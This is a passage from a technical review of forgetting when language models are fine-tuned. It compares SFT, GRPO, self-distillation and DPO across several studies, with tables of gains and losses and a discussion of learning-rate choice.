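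The Countdown row shows the largest gap in the table, but it is also the comparison least fair to SFT. Joshi and colleagues left Countdown out of their reruns because the released SFT answers contain no reasoning. Under GRPO, the model could write out its reasoning because the prompt included an instruction to think before answering. SFT on answers without reasoning probably trained the model to stop explaining its answers, much as training on short factual answers did in the experiments of Shi and colleagues.

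Results on AlpacaEval, a chat test that Chen and colleagues added, support this reading. The test measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to GPT-4's. The Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training, 0.0% after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after GRPO. The Qwen model won 36.5%, 0.4% and 34.6%. A model that still replied in ordinary paragraphs would have won at least a few comparisons. But SFT on MMLU, where the prompt asks for reasoning, also cut the Llama model's win rate to 11.6%, so missing reasoning cannot fully explain the losses.

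On IFEval, SFT gained about seven points more than GRPO in both models, so those rows do not compare the methods at equal gains. GRPO's only clear drop, 3.4 points, was in the Llama row for IFEval. SFT's drop there was eight times as large.

In the two smaller models, GRPO's effect ranged from a 0.6-point gain to a 1.6-point drop, while SFT caused drops of 6.2 to 29.5 points. Self-SFT caused drops of 3.0 to 34.6 points, and on MMLU it led to more forgetting than standard SFT in both models. Training on the starting model's own answers therefore did not reliably protect against forgetting.

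In July 2025, Lai and colleagues had also reported that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. They attributed this to how the algorithm computes advantages, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues attribute it to on-policy data.

### SFT with smaller steps

Joshi and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how experimenters choose SFT settings, usually by keeping those that score best on the target task. When several settings score almost equally well on that task, the one chosen may do great damage to other skills.

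Their clearest example is tool use with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran SFT for two epochs with large steps (a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64) and for two epochs with small steps (a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16).

| Test | Starting model | SFT, large steps | SFT, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (target) | 41.24 | 67.35 | 66.32 |
| IFEval | 73.26 | 40.05 | 69.86 |
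| HumanEval | 64.02 | 47.36 | 61.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.86 | 36.11 | 45.74 |
| HellaSwag | 61.99 | 58.27 | 61.10 |
| MMLU | 71.76 | 70.48 | 71.57 |
| WinoGrande | 70.96 | 73.32 | 71.77 |
| Average of the six old tasks | 64.97 | 54.26 | 63.54 |

Small steps gave up 1.03 points of tool-use gain and kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 items, so 1.03 points is a single question. On the strength of that one question, a developer who looked only at tool use would have chosen the model that lost 33 points on IFEval over the one that lost 3. (These tests left out the chat template, following the earlier protocol, so users might see somewhat different losses.)

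Smaller steps also worked when the researchers trained one model on chemistry and then on tool use. With large steps in the second stage of SFT, the model reached 64.26% on tool use but lost most of what it had learned about chemistry. When they used smaller steps in that stage alone, the model kept both skills.

They then reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, using the released training data and evaluation code. The large-step runs used a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 8-billion-parameter model and 10⁻⁴ for the 1-billion-parameter model. The small-step runs used batch sizes of 16 or 32 and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The last column of the table shows the gain minus the drop.

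| Model and target task | Training | Gain | Drop | Gain − drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | SFT, large steps | 9.3 | 33.0 | −23.7 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | SFT, small steps | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.7 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | GRPO | 12.0 | 1.2 | 10.7 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | SFT, large steps | 22.6 | 25.9 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | SFT, small steps | 18.2 | 1.6 | 16.6 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | GRPO | 21.4 | 2.0 | 19.4 |
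| Llama 1B, MMLU | SFT, large steps | 4.3 | 24.0 | −19.7 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | SFT, small steps | 6.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | GRPO | 8.7 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | SFT, large steps | 26.3 | 20.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | SFT, small steps | 24.6 | 3.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | GRPO | 21.6 | 0.3 | 21.3 |

In the first comparison, small-step SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU with no loss on average. Large steps did worse even on the target task, so they had no advantage. In the other three comparisons, small steps removed most of SFT's forgetting, but GRPO still did better when both the gain on the target task and the drop on other tasks were counted.

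Two of the four differences between small-step SFT and GRPO are too small to support a conclusion. GRPO's gain on MMLU with the 8-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs, and the two methods differ by only 0.6 points on IFEval with the smaller model. GRPO's lead on MMLU with the smaller model is reliable, and its lead on IFEval with the larger one probably is too. The comparison also favours SFT because Joshi and colleagues chose the small-step settings with retention in mind but ran GRPO at a single setting in each case. Better tuning might have improved GRPO's results.

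### How small the steps must be

An earlier study, *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ preserved general ability much better than higher rates did, usually with a similar score on the target task. The study trained models on clinical calculations from patient notes (the MedCalc dataset) and on judging how well a product matches a shopping query (ESCI). It measured general ability by the average score on IFEval, HumanEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

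The range of safe learning rates also depended on the training answers. When the shopping answers contained only the final label, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ did about as well as 10⁻⁶, but answers with written reasoning required the lower rate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the number of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, because these tokens produce the largest corrections. A long solution written by another model presumably contains many of them.

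Even with small learning rates, the models still lost some general ability in certain cases, and in others the lowest rate noticeably reduced the target score. The researchers also tried TALR, a modified loss that gives less weight to improbable tokens. On MedCalc, averaged over three models, it raised general ability from 69.2% to 71.7% but lowered the target score from 53.4% to 50.1%.

No learning rate is small in every setting, so developers have to find a safe one for their own model and data. Lin and colleagues list 5 × 10⁻⁶ among the relatively large rates that earlier studies used, but Joshi and colleagues used it for one of their runs with the least forgetting, and used rates two to six times higher for other runs with little forgetting.

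Batch size matters mainly because it changes the number of updates. In Joshi and colleagues' sweeps, a batch size of 16 at low learning rates gave target scores about as good as, or better than, those from larger batches, without extra forgetting. A third epoch at a low learning rate raised the chemistry score slightly, but not to the level that two epochs reached at a higher rate.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

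RLVR depends on a program that checks answers, which many tasks lack. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains on-policy from example answers alone. Joshi and colleagues used SDFT instead of RLVR as the on-policy method in their largest comparison.

SDFT uses the model in two roles. The student sees only the prompt x, while the teacher sees the prompt together with an example answer y\*. The student writes its own answer ŷ. At every token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's:

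L(SDFT) = average over ŷ sampled from π of Σₜ KL( π_T(· | x, y\*, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁) ‖ π(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁) )

Here π is the student and π_T is the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. After each update, the teacher's weights become (1 − α) times their old value plus α times the student's current weights. Joshi and colleagues used an α of 0.01 or 0.05.

Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Lima, and the example answer is a correct call to a weather tool. When the student reaches the date in its own call, it gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.2 and "today" 0.8. The teacher, which has seen the example, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. This token adds 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) = 1.15 to the loss. A token on which the two roles agree adds nothing. Ordinary SFT would also have penalised the student wherever its own wording differed from the example's.

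SDFT works only if the example makes the model a better teacher. It does on the tool-use task, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems unaided and 100% with the matching example in the prompt. Smaller models learn less well from examples in the prompt, and with a 3-billion-parameter model SDFT did worse than SFT on chemistry. SDFT beat SFT by four points at 7 billion parameters and by seven points at 14 billion.

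Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained with SDFT learned chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning without significant loss of older skills, whereas models trained with SFT forgot substantially on each. They also trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy on the medical task itself from 31.2% to 23.5% and cut its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens. The student in SDFT imitates a version of itself that still reasons at length, so the short examples suppress its reasoning much less.

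This strength also limits SDFT, which the researchers had difficulty using to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. Students also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text…" from a teacher that had been given a text. SDFT needed about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time, because the student has to write answers during training. Joshi and colleagues reported that training with SDFT took 1.9 times the resources of SFT in their runs.

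The comparison between SDFT and SFT had the weakness that Joshi and colleagues criticise, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried a range of settings for each rival method and reported the model with the highest score on the target task.

### Choosing settings for both gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues instead choose the settings that maximise

U = gain − drop

They compute U on one set of questions and report results on another, except for tool use, where 97 questions were too few to split. They ran SFT at seven learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and three batch sizes from 16 to 64, for a total of 21 settings. SDFT had 42 because they also tried two values of α. The target tasks were chemistry, tool use and multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. They added MATH, the two safety tests and a second set of programming problems to the six old benchmarks, for nine categories in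 all. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best settings by this criterion gave the following results.

| Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SFT U | SDFT gain | SDFT drop | SDFT U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 |

SFT and SDFT are nearly equal on chemistry and tool use, while SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam. Choosing settings by the target score alone would have increased SFT's gain on chemistry by 2.2 points, but also its drop by 7.1 points. For SDFT on the bar exam, the same rule would have increased the gain by 0.1 points and the drop by 3.1.

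If a developer decides in advance that the average may fall by no more than 3 points, the two methods do about equally well on chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam SFT gains only 7.3 points while SDFT gains 18.5. So on some tasks, no setting in the sweep lets SFT learn much without forgetting, at least when the rest of the recipe stays fixed. The pattern was similar in a 14-billion-parameter model. Training on the bar exam with SFT raised the exam score by 19.9 points and lowered the average by 5.3, compared with a gain of 24.6 and a loss of 3.0 for SDFT.

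The criterion averages the old abilities, so "little or no forgetting" fairly describes the averages in the best cases but can hide large losses in single skills. After chemistry training, the SFT model whose average fell 1.4 points dropped from 73.3% to 64.2% on IFEval but gained nearly 6 points in programming. SDFT, despite being on-policy, did even worse on IFEval, at 57.7%. After bar-exam training, both methods lost about 23 points on IFEval, and scores for resisting jailbreaks fell from 21.5% to 10.7% with SFT and 11.8% with SDFT. SFT also lost 19 points on MATH, against 2 for SDFT.

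In these sweeps, scores fell most on tests that require a written response. At the highest learning rate, those scores fell by 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and method, while multiple-choice scores fell by 3 to 8 points. Shi and colleagues found the same contrast.

Joshi and colleagues found that testing only three of the nine categories (MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest) led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine, for both methods and all three target tasks. But these three tests would not have revealed the fall on IFEval, which the average over all nine also hides. They also describe a search that starts with the smallest batch size and lowers the learning rate whenever the drop exceeds 2 points. It needed four SFT runs per task instead of 21 and found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but its setting for the bar exam was 2.7 points of U below the best. Neither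 the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights moved during training distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones.

### Which results the reruns leave standing

*RL's Razor* tuned its SFT baseline fairly carefully. Its sweep included a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16 and two epochs, the same small-step setting that later worked for tool use. It also compared frontiers, which take into account retention as well as gain. The sweep did not go below 1 × 10⁻⁵, so it missed the range that Lin and colleagues found safest, but lower rates would mainly have added runs that learned less.

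The chemistry results are harder to reconcile because both groups ran SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shenfeld and colleagues report that high accuracy required substantial forgetting, whereas Joshi and colleagues gained 34.6 points while losing 1.4 points of old ability. The two groups may partly be describing the same tradeoff curve. In Joshi and colleagues' sweep, the last 2.2 points of gain came with a 7.1-point loss of old ability, which resembles the rapid decline near the top that Shenfeld and colleagues describe. The groups also used somewhat different tests of retention. However, Joshi and colleagues could not fully reproduce the SFT forgetting reported in the self-distillation paper, which used the same chemistry and tool-use tasks, even when they chose settings by the target score alone, and they do not know why.

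The later study did not rerun any of the GRPO frontiers from *RL's Razor*. GRPO might therefore still beat well-tuned SFT on chemistry and tool use, though SFT's drop of 1.4 points leaves little room for improvement. The later study also leaves out mathematics as a target task, where the earlier study found the widest gap. In mathematics, SFT has to imitate long solutions by a very different model, and the findings on written reasoning suggest that the range of safe learning rates is narrowest there.

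Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection about learning rates. They report that a lower rate reduced forgetting but did not reach the same target score, even after ten epochs. However, they tested this only for Self-SFT, and only at rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The small-step runs that worked for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model used a rate between those two, 2 × 10⁻⁵, with a batch size of 16 and answers from the 70-billion-parameter model. On MMLU, these small steps reached a higher target score than large steps did, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' finding. On IFEval, the finding partly holds, since small-step SFT on the 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.4 points less than large-step SFT and 3.2 points less than GRPO.

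It is also unclear what learning rate the original SFT runs used. Chen and colleagues report 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger models, but Joshi and colleagues found 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the released training script. The higher rate fits the results better. The rerun on IFEval produced a drop of 25.9 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵, close to the original 27.8, but only 1.6 points at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with a smaller batch. If the original runs used the rate in the script, the main table compares GRPO with SFT at a rate that was far too high for these models.

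### Robustness to settings

The strongest remaining argument for RLVR may be that it is less sensitive to training settings. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* varied the learning rate and length of training for both SFT and GRPO. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which the model sorts small photographs into 10 or 100 categories. With GRPO, the model forgot very little at any setting. With SFT, forgetting depended heavily on the settings, and high learning rates improved accuracy on the photographs but caused severe losses on other tasks. Sorting photographs is a narrow task with one-word answers, so GRPO may be more sensitive to its settings on tasks with long answers.

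SDFT, which trains on the model's own answers, also tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT. In the sweeps by Joshi and colleagues, the learning rate could rise further with SDFT than with SFT between the first mild loss and an average drop of 12 points. Beyond that point, SDFT usually did less damage. But at high enough learning rates, its average drop still exceeded 12 points on every task. The researchers did not run a similar sweep for GRPO.

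A wide margin is valuable because developers can tune only against the skill losses they measure. Someone who adapts a model for legal work may test its mathematics and coding but not whether it still follows a requested format. With SFT, they would then be choosing a learning rate based on an incomplete list of old skills. RLVR makes that list less important but takes more compute. *RL's Razor* used 64 sampled answers per prompt, whereas SFT needs no sampling during training, so a developer could do many SFT runs with the compute needed for one RLVR run.

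Few developers of specialised models seem to tune SFT for retention. In October 2026 Tang and colleagues still found that released SFT models scored an average of 33.2 points lower on general abilities than the models they came from. Many of those models had learned to write long mathematical solutions, a much larger change in behaviour than learning to call a tool or answer chemistry questions. The experiments with small steps include no such case, so we cannot infer from them how much of the 33-point drop better settings would have prevented.

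## Preference tuning in controlled experiments

An early report of forgetting in chat models came from preference tuning. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, a base model, into an assistant called InstructGPT. They ran SFT on answers written by contractors. They then had contractors rank several answers to each prompt, trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scored highly. People strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but it did worse at answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), at HellaSwag, and at translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax".

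Their remedy was to mix in some of the original pretraining. The combined objective, which training maximises, is

J = average over sampled answers of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / πSFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average over pretraining text of log π(text)

Here r is the reward model's score and πSFT is the model after SFT. The β term is a KL penalty like the one in GRPO, and the last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Mixing in ordinary text reduced the drop in scores on every affected benchmark and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, with little effect on how much people liked the answers. DROP, SQuAD and translation remained somewhat below GPT-3. Raising β instead worked less well, because it lost much of the reward and never fully restored scores on SQuAD or DROP.

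The alignment tax is a loss relative to a base model, so it includes any effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It therefore doesn't show that preference tuning would damage a model that already follows instructions.

DPO has the same goal but uses stored pairs instead of a reward model and fresh samples. InstructGPT's penalty applied to whatever the model wrote during training, whereas the DPO loss does not directly limit answers outside the pairs. This is a reason to expect more forgetting from DPO. Unlike SFT, however, plain DPO does not require the model to reproduce an answer word for word.

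### The CapTrack experiment

Thede and colleagues ran the largest comparison of SFT and DPO on instruction-tuned models. They used Qwen 3 models with 4, 14 and 80 billion parameters, Llama models with 8 and 70 billion, and Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion. They trained each of the seven with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO, once for law and once for medicine. The SFT data had 60,000 examples, half from the target profession. The DPO data had 126,000 pairs, 40% from the target profession. The rest of both datasets was general conversation, reasoning and programming.

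CapTrack draws on 28 existing benchmarks for its three groups of tests:

- What a model can do covers knowledge, mathematics, programming, reasoning and reading, and whether these survive rephrased questions, a change of subject or another language.
- What it does by default covers when it refuses, how much relevant information it includes, and how long and how heavily formatted its answers are.
- How it carries out instructions covers obeying constraints, producing valid structured output, calling tools, remembering earlier turns, handling long documents and citing sources.

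All results are relative changes from the starting model, so a four-point loss counts as −5% for a model that starts at 80 but −10% for one that starts at 40. This complicates comparisons between model families, as Thede and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o-mini scored the models on 14 of the 52 metrics, and replacing it with other judges changed the relative results little.

### SFT and DPO at the same settings

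SFT caused the most forgetting in all three groups and in both professions. The main runs gave DPO an advantage, though, because its learning rate was a fifth of SFT's (2 × 10⁻⁷ against 10⁻⁶) and its data were different. Thede and colleagues therefore ran DPO again with the amount of data, the share of professional material, the learning rate and the batch size all matched to SFT's. The average change was −2.71% for DPO, close to the −2.43% of its original runs, and −12.66% for SFT. (The appendix describes the SFT figure as "up to" about −12.7%, so it may be the worst case rather than the average.)

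This is good evidence that a lower learning rate does not explain DPO's advantage. It is weaker evidence about the loss function, since matching the share of legal material does not make the texts the same. The SFT answers may still have been shorter, or further from the model's own style, than the preferred answers in the DPO data.

SFT's learning rate was also low for this literature. Lin and colleagues had found this rate safest, so oversized steps are a less obvious explanation for the loss here than in the experiments that Joshi and colleagues reran. The loss was probably so large at this low rate partly because CapTrack counts changes in habits as well as skills, and many of the biggest changes were in habits. The table shows some of the changes after SFT on legal data, in percent, averaged over the models in each family.

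| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant points covered | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length and elaboration of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |
| Instruction following | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |

A lawyer might welcome shorter answers with fewer emojis, and Thede and colleagues say such drift may be harmless or even useful. Answers that miss relevant points are harder to defend. The results of one refusal test are also ambiguous. The researchers cut the last 100 tokens from a long prompt, which removed the question at the end. A good response would point out that something was missing. After SFT, scores on this test fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma because the models refused to answer more often, but a model that refuses to answer a missing question has not obviously become worse.

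Other losses were clearly drops in performance. SFT lowered the knowledge and skills score by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and programming. Llama's reasoning score fell by 8.2% with SFT, compared with 1.2% with DPO, and the SFT model wrote fewer reasoning steps. Llama became 16.6% worse and Gemma 10.2% worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns. Citations became 4.6% to 8.2% worse across all three model families, mainly because the models cited the wrong source.

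Multilingual ability declined more than any other skill. SFT lowered Llama's performance by 29.4% on school mathematics in ten languages and reading questions in six. Gemma, which was fragile on most other skills, was largely unaffected, while Qwen, usually the most stable family, declined along with Llama. Larger models held up little better than smaller ones, except on citation accuracy, where smaller models lost more. Developers therefore can't assume that a family or size that held up well on one skill will do so on another.

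### What DPO damages

DPO's average effect was small, but some losses were substantial. Multilingual scores fell by about 9%. Llama became 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests, and Qwen 1.1% less likely. Qwen's tool use declined by 5.3%, mostly on multi-step tasks, and answers became up to 6.7% less elaborate.

Refusals weakened here, but in the audits of released models, DPO and related stages made some models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Whether refusals rise or fall presumably depends on which answers the preference data favour. Pairs that reward full and useful professional advice may teach a model to comply, whereas pairs written for safety teach it to decline.

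Refusals can also look stable on one test while safety deteriorates on another. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London changed the political values of two open Qwen models. The team first edited the weights to suppress unwanted responses, then ran DPO on pairs chosen to fit a written constitution. General ability, measured on 18 of CapTrack's benchmarks, stayed within a point of its starting value, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. Those tests ran with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. With it on, the larger model's score in adversarial safety tests fell from 95.9 to 78.8, and a separate robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2. The smaller model lost less than two points on each. The weight edit, rather than DPO, may have caused this damage.

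### Repairing SFT with DPO

Many developers run DPO after SFT, and in CapTrack, DPO undid part of the damage from SFT. Llama's decline in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. Its coverage of relevant points went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. Mathematics performance partly recovered, and programming recovered less consistently. Performance in multi-turn conversations improved but remained clearly worse than before training.

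Some of this recovery may be superficial. A judge scores coverage by checking how many points from a reference answer appear in the response, and a longer response has more chances to include them. Thede and colleagues say DPO may compensate by padding answers instead of restoring the earlier behaviour, but they leave that question to later work.

A smaller study also found a partial recovery, as well as cases with no recovery. Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, tried to turn Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct into a statistics specialist. They ran SFT on several mixtures of statistical and mathematical material, and followed some runs with DPO or GRPO. The target test was a set of questions from a US school statistics exam. The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the mixtures. ARC tests school science.

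| Training | GSM8K | Statistics (target) | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.4 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| SFT, with general conversation data | 58.5 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| The same, then GRPO (three settings) | 54.0 to 57.2 | 40.1 to 40.4 | 35.3 to 39.9 |
| The same, then DPO | 57.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| SFT, without general conversation data | 54.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| The same, then DPO | 59.0 | 41.5 | 41.8 |

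DPO does not automatically restore skills lost in SFT, and it can lower scores itself. It recovered a little under half of the points that models lost on GSM8K and ARC after SFT on the second mixture, but none after SFT on the first. Every trained model in the table stayed below the starting model on both tests. Zeng and Huang also applied DPO to base models that had gone through SFT, which lowered GSM8K by 6.0 points in one pipeline and 9.5 in another.

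The SFT mixtures in the table included GSM8K's training problems, and the DPO data included about 2,400 pairs on mathematics, so GSM8K is not really an out-of-domain task in this study. This makes the fall in GSM8K scores more surprising and the recovery less so. Even SFT on GSM8K's training problems alone lowered one model's score on the test problems from 64.4 to 55.1.

Zeng and Huang have only weak evidence for their conclusion that DPO is more stable than GRPO. They never tried GRPO on the second mixture, where DPO did best, and they could do only a few runs of any kind. On the first mixture, the clearest difference is that one GRPO setting lowered the ARC score by five points. On the 287-question statistics test, the best model answered 11 more questions correctly than the starting model, and the highest GRPO score exceeds DPO's by one question.

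### Whether DPO learned less

DPO's low forgetting would be unimpressive if it had also taught the models little. Thede and colleagues say they chose the learning rates so that both methods would do about equally well in the target profession, and their results let us check this. The table gives medians over the seven models. The first three rows are percentage changes from the starting model. The last row is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's medical advice to the starting model's, so 50% would mean no change.

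| Test | SFT | DPO | SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | +1.2 | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| HealthAdvice (classifying strength of advice) | +3.6 | +3.1 | +6.1 |
| PubMed Causal (classifying claims about causes) | +34.2 | +4.0 | +26.3 |
| AskDocs (preferred advice, win rate) | 30.4 | 79.2 | 84.5 |

In law, DPO produced a larger gain than SFT in five of the seven models, so in this domain it did not avoid forgetting merely because the models learned less. But the gains were small with both methods. The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.09% on LegalBench with DPO and lost 0.69% with SFT, so any forgetting came with little or no improvement on this benchmark.

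The medical results depend on the test. SFT beat DPO on PubMed Causal in all seven models, and DPO lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 45%. On AskDocs, the judge found every model's advice worse after SFT and better after DPO. Thede and colleagues expected this, because the DPO data contained preferences of the same kind. On HealthAdvice, scores after SFT fell by as much as 34% and rose by as much as 140%, which suggests that some models had mainly gained or lost the ability to answer in the required categories.

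These gains come from the main runs, not the matched one, so the comparison at equal learning rates doesn't show how much each method taught the model. The experiment also used one configuration per method and a single pass through the data, so it gives one point for each method, whereas *RL's Razor* traced a frontier. A gentler or longer SFT run might have reached a better balance between learning and forgetting. With DPO at a higher learning rate, the model might have learned more about causal claims and forgotten more elsewhere.

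### GRPO with a reward model

Thede and colleagues also used GRPO to train three of the models (Qwen 3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B), each for one pass through about 41,000 legal examples. The average change was about −4%, which they describe as comparable to DPO. Skills and default behaviour changed only slightly. The models' ability to carry out instructions declined more, especially for Llama, which became worse at obeying constraints and producing output in a required format.

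The rewards came from a learned model, as in InstructGPT, here trained to judge legal answers, so these runs were not RLVR. Such a model can give a high score to a fluent legal essay that ignores the requested format, and training would then reinforce the mistake. The losses in Llama might therefore come from the reward rather than from GRPO. Thede and colleagues call these runs preliminary and give no figures for legal or medical gains, so we can't tell whether GRPO offered a better trade-off between gains and losses than DPO.

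### Where the preferred answers come from

The source of the preferred answers can matter a great deal for DPO. In *METIS-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) used DPO to prepare the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B for later reinforcement learning. Both answers in each of their roughly 9,000 pairs were correct, but only the preferred one put its reasoning and answer between the required tags. They tried preferred answers from several models and tested the results on MEGA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 500 practical tasks with images.

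| Source of the preferred answers | After DPO | After DPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 27.0 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| The starting model itself | 35.4 | 37.9 |
| A copy of the starting model after some GRPO | 37.5 | 39.2 |

The starting model scored 35.1. Training it on answers from the 32-billion-parameter model lowered its score by eight points, and reinforcement learning afterwards recovered fewer than three of them. Training it on its own answers did not lower the score. The researchers note that the 32-billion-parameter model's writing style differed most from that of the model being trained. The gain in the last row is less surprising, since GRPO had already improved the copy at reasoning tasks. The drop did not extend to MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, where scores rose with every source of answers.

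The same work compares DPO with SFT on the preferred answers alone, and reports that DPO generalises better "out of distribution". The test was much narrower than that phrase suggests, because the prompt asked for the same kind of response between tags with different names. SFT-trained models more often failed to adapt to the new names, which is a real but limited loss of instruction following. After GRPO, the model prepared with DPO averaged 50.0 over five benchmarks and the one prepared with SFT averaged 47.7. Both were above the starting model's 43.3, and the later training covered similar tasks, so these averages measure learning more than retention.

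The DPO training in this study added the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, with equal weight. Without that addition, both answers in a pair became less likely during training, and the likelihood of the rejected one fell faster, which the DPO loss permits. With it, the preferred answer became more likely. CapTrack's DPO runs list a similar setting, with a weight of 0.2, that adds an SFT loss of this kind in common training software. Neither study therefore isolates the effect of the DPO loss, but both suggest that a model can be trained with a moderate amount of SFT and still forget little when the training also contrasts preferred and rejected answers.

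### Merging, low-rank training and general data

Thede and colleagues tested three common ways to reduce the damage from SFT. The first, model merging, combines the weights of the trained model with those of the starting model. The second, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Both methods reduced forgetting, but they also reduced the improvement in law. Keeping the merged model closer to the trained one, or using a higher rank, increased both learning and forgetting.

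The pattern held for four merging methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for LoRA at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. Merging after SFT and then running DPO did somewhat better, recovering part of the legal improvement while keeping some of the protection that merging provided.

The third approach was to change the data. Replacing the legal mixture with general instruction data of the same size did not consistently reduce forgetting, so specialised subject matter was not the main cause. Adding general examples to the legal ones did not reliably help either. This seems to conflict with Ouyang and colleagues, who succeeded by mixing in pretraining text. The difference may be because their extra text came from the distribution on which GPT-3 had learned the abilities in question. General instruction datasets contain answers written by other people and other models, and SFT on them changes the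 model further.

*Thomson*, which several of CapTrack's creators worked on, applies these findings. It adapts Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work without a separate SFT stage, because of the risk of rapid forgetting. It continues pretraining on professional text, merges the result with the earlier model, and then runs DPO followed by reinforcement learning. Instruction following rose from 85.6 to 91.4 and the average over all benchmarks from 73.0 to 78.5, while programming fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

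## Experiments in which RLVR causes forgetting

The controlled experiments that favour RLVR mostly trained text models and reported average scores on a few other tasks. In 2026 several groups tested RLVR under different conditions, and some found large losses. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, after training vision-language models on one task at a time and testing them on ten benchmarks that the training did not cover.

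### The worst-k curve

Kumar and colleagues propose a measure that keeps gains on some benchmarks from masking losses on others. They compute each benchmark's change relative to its starting score, then average the k lowest changes, for every k from one up to the number of benchmarks. If training changes four benchmarks by +10%, +8%, +2% and −20%, the worst-1 value is −20%. The worst-2 value is (−20 + 2)/2 = −9%, and the worst-3 value is (−20 + 2 + 8)/3 = −3.3%. The worst-4 value is the ordinary average, which is zero despite the 20% loss on one benchmark.

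The worst-1 value is also biased toward showing forgetting, because it takes the lowest of ten results, and chance would lower some scores even if training changed nothing. For the smallest model in this study, the sampling error of a score is typically about 5% of the score. A worst fall of 5% or even 10% may therefore mean little, but a fall of 30% is too large to be explained by sampling error.

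### Training on one visual task

Kumar and colleagues started with the instruct versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained each one on three tasks separately, for 600 steps per run. In Navigation, the model is shown a grid and writes a sequence of moves. MedBookVQA consists of multiple-choice questions about medical images, and Puzzle consists of multiple-choice visual puzzles. The ten benchmarks cover mathematics and science problems with images, everyday photographs, documents, charts and counting objects.

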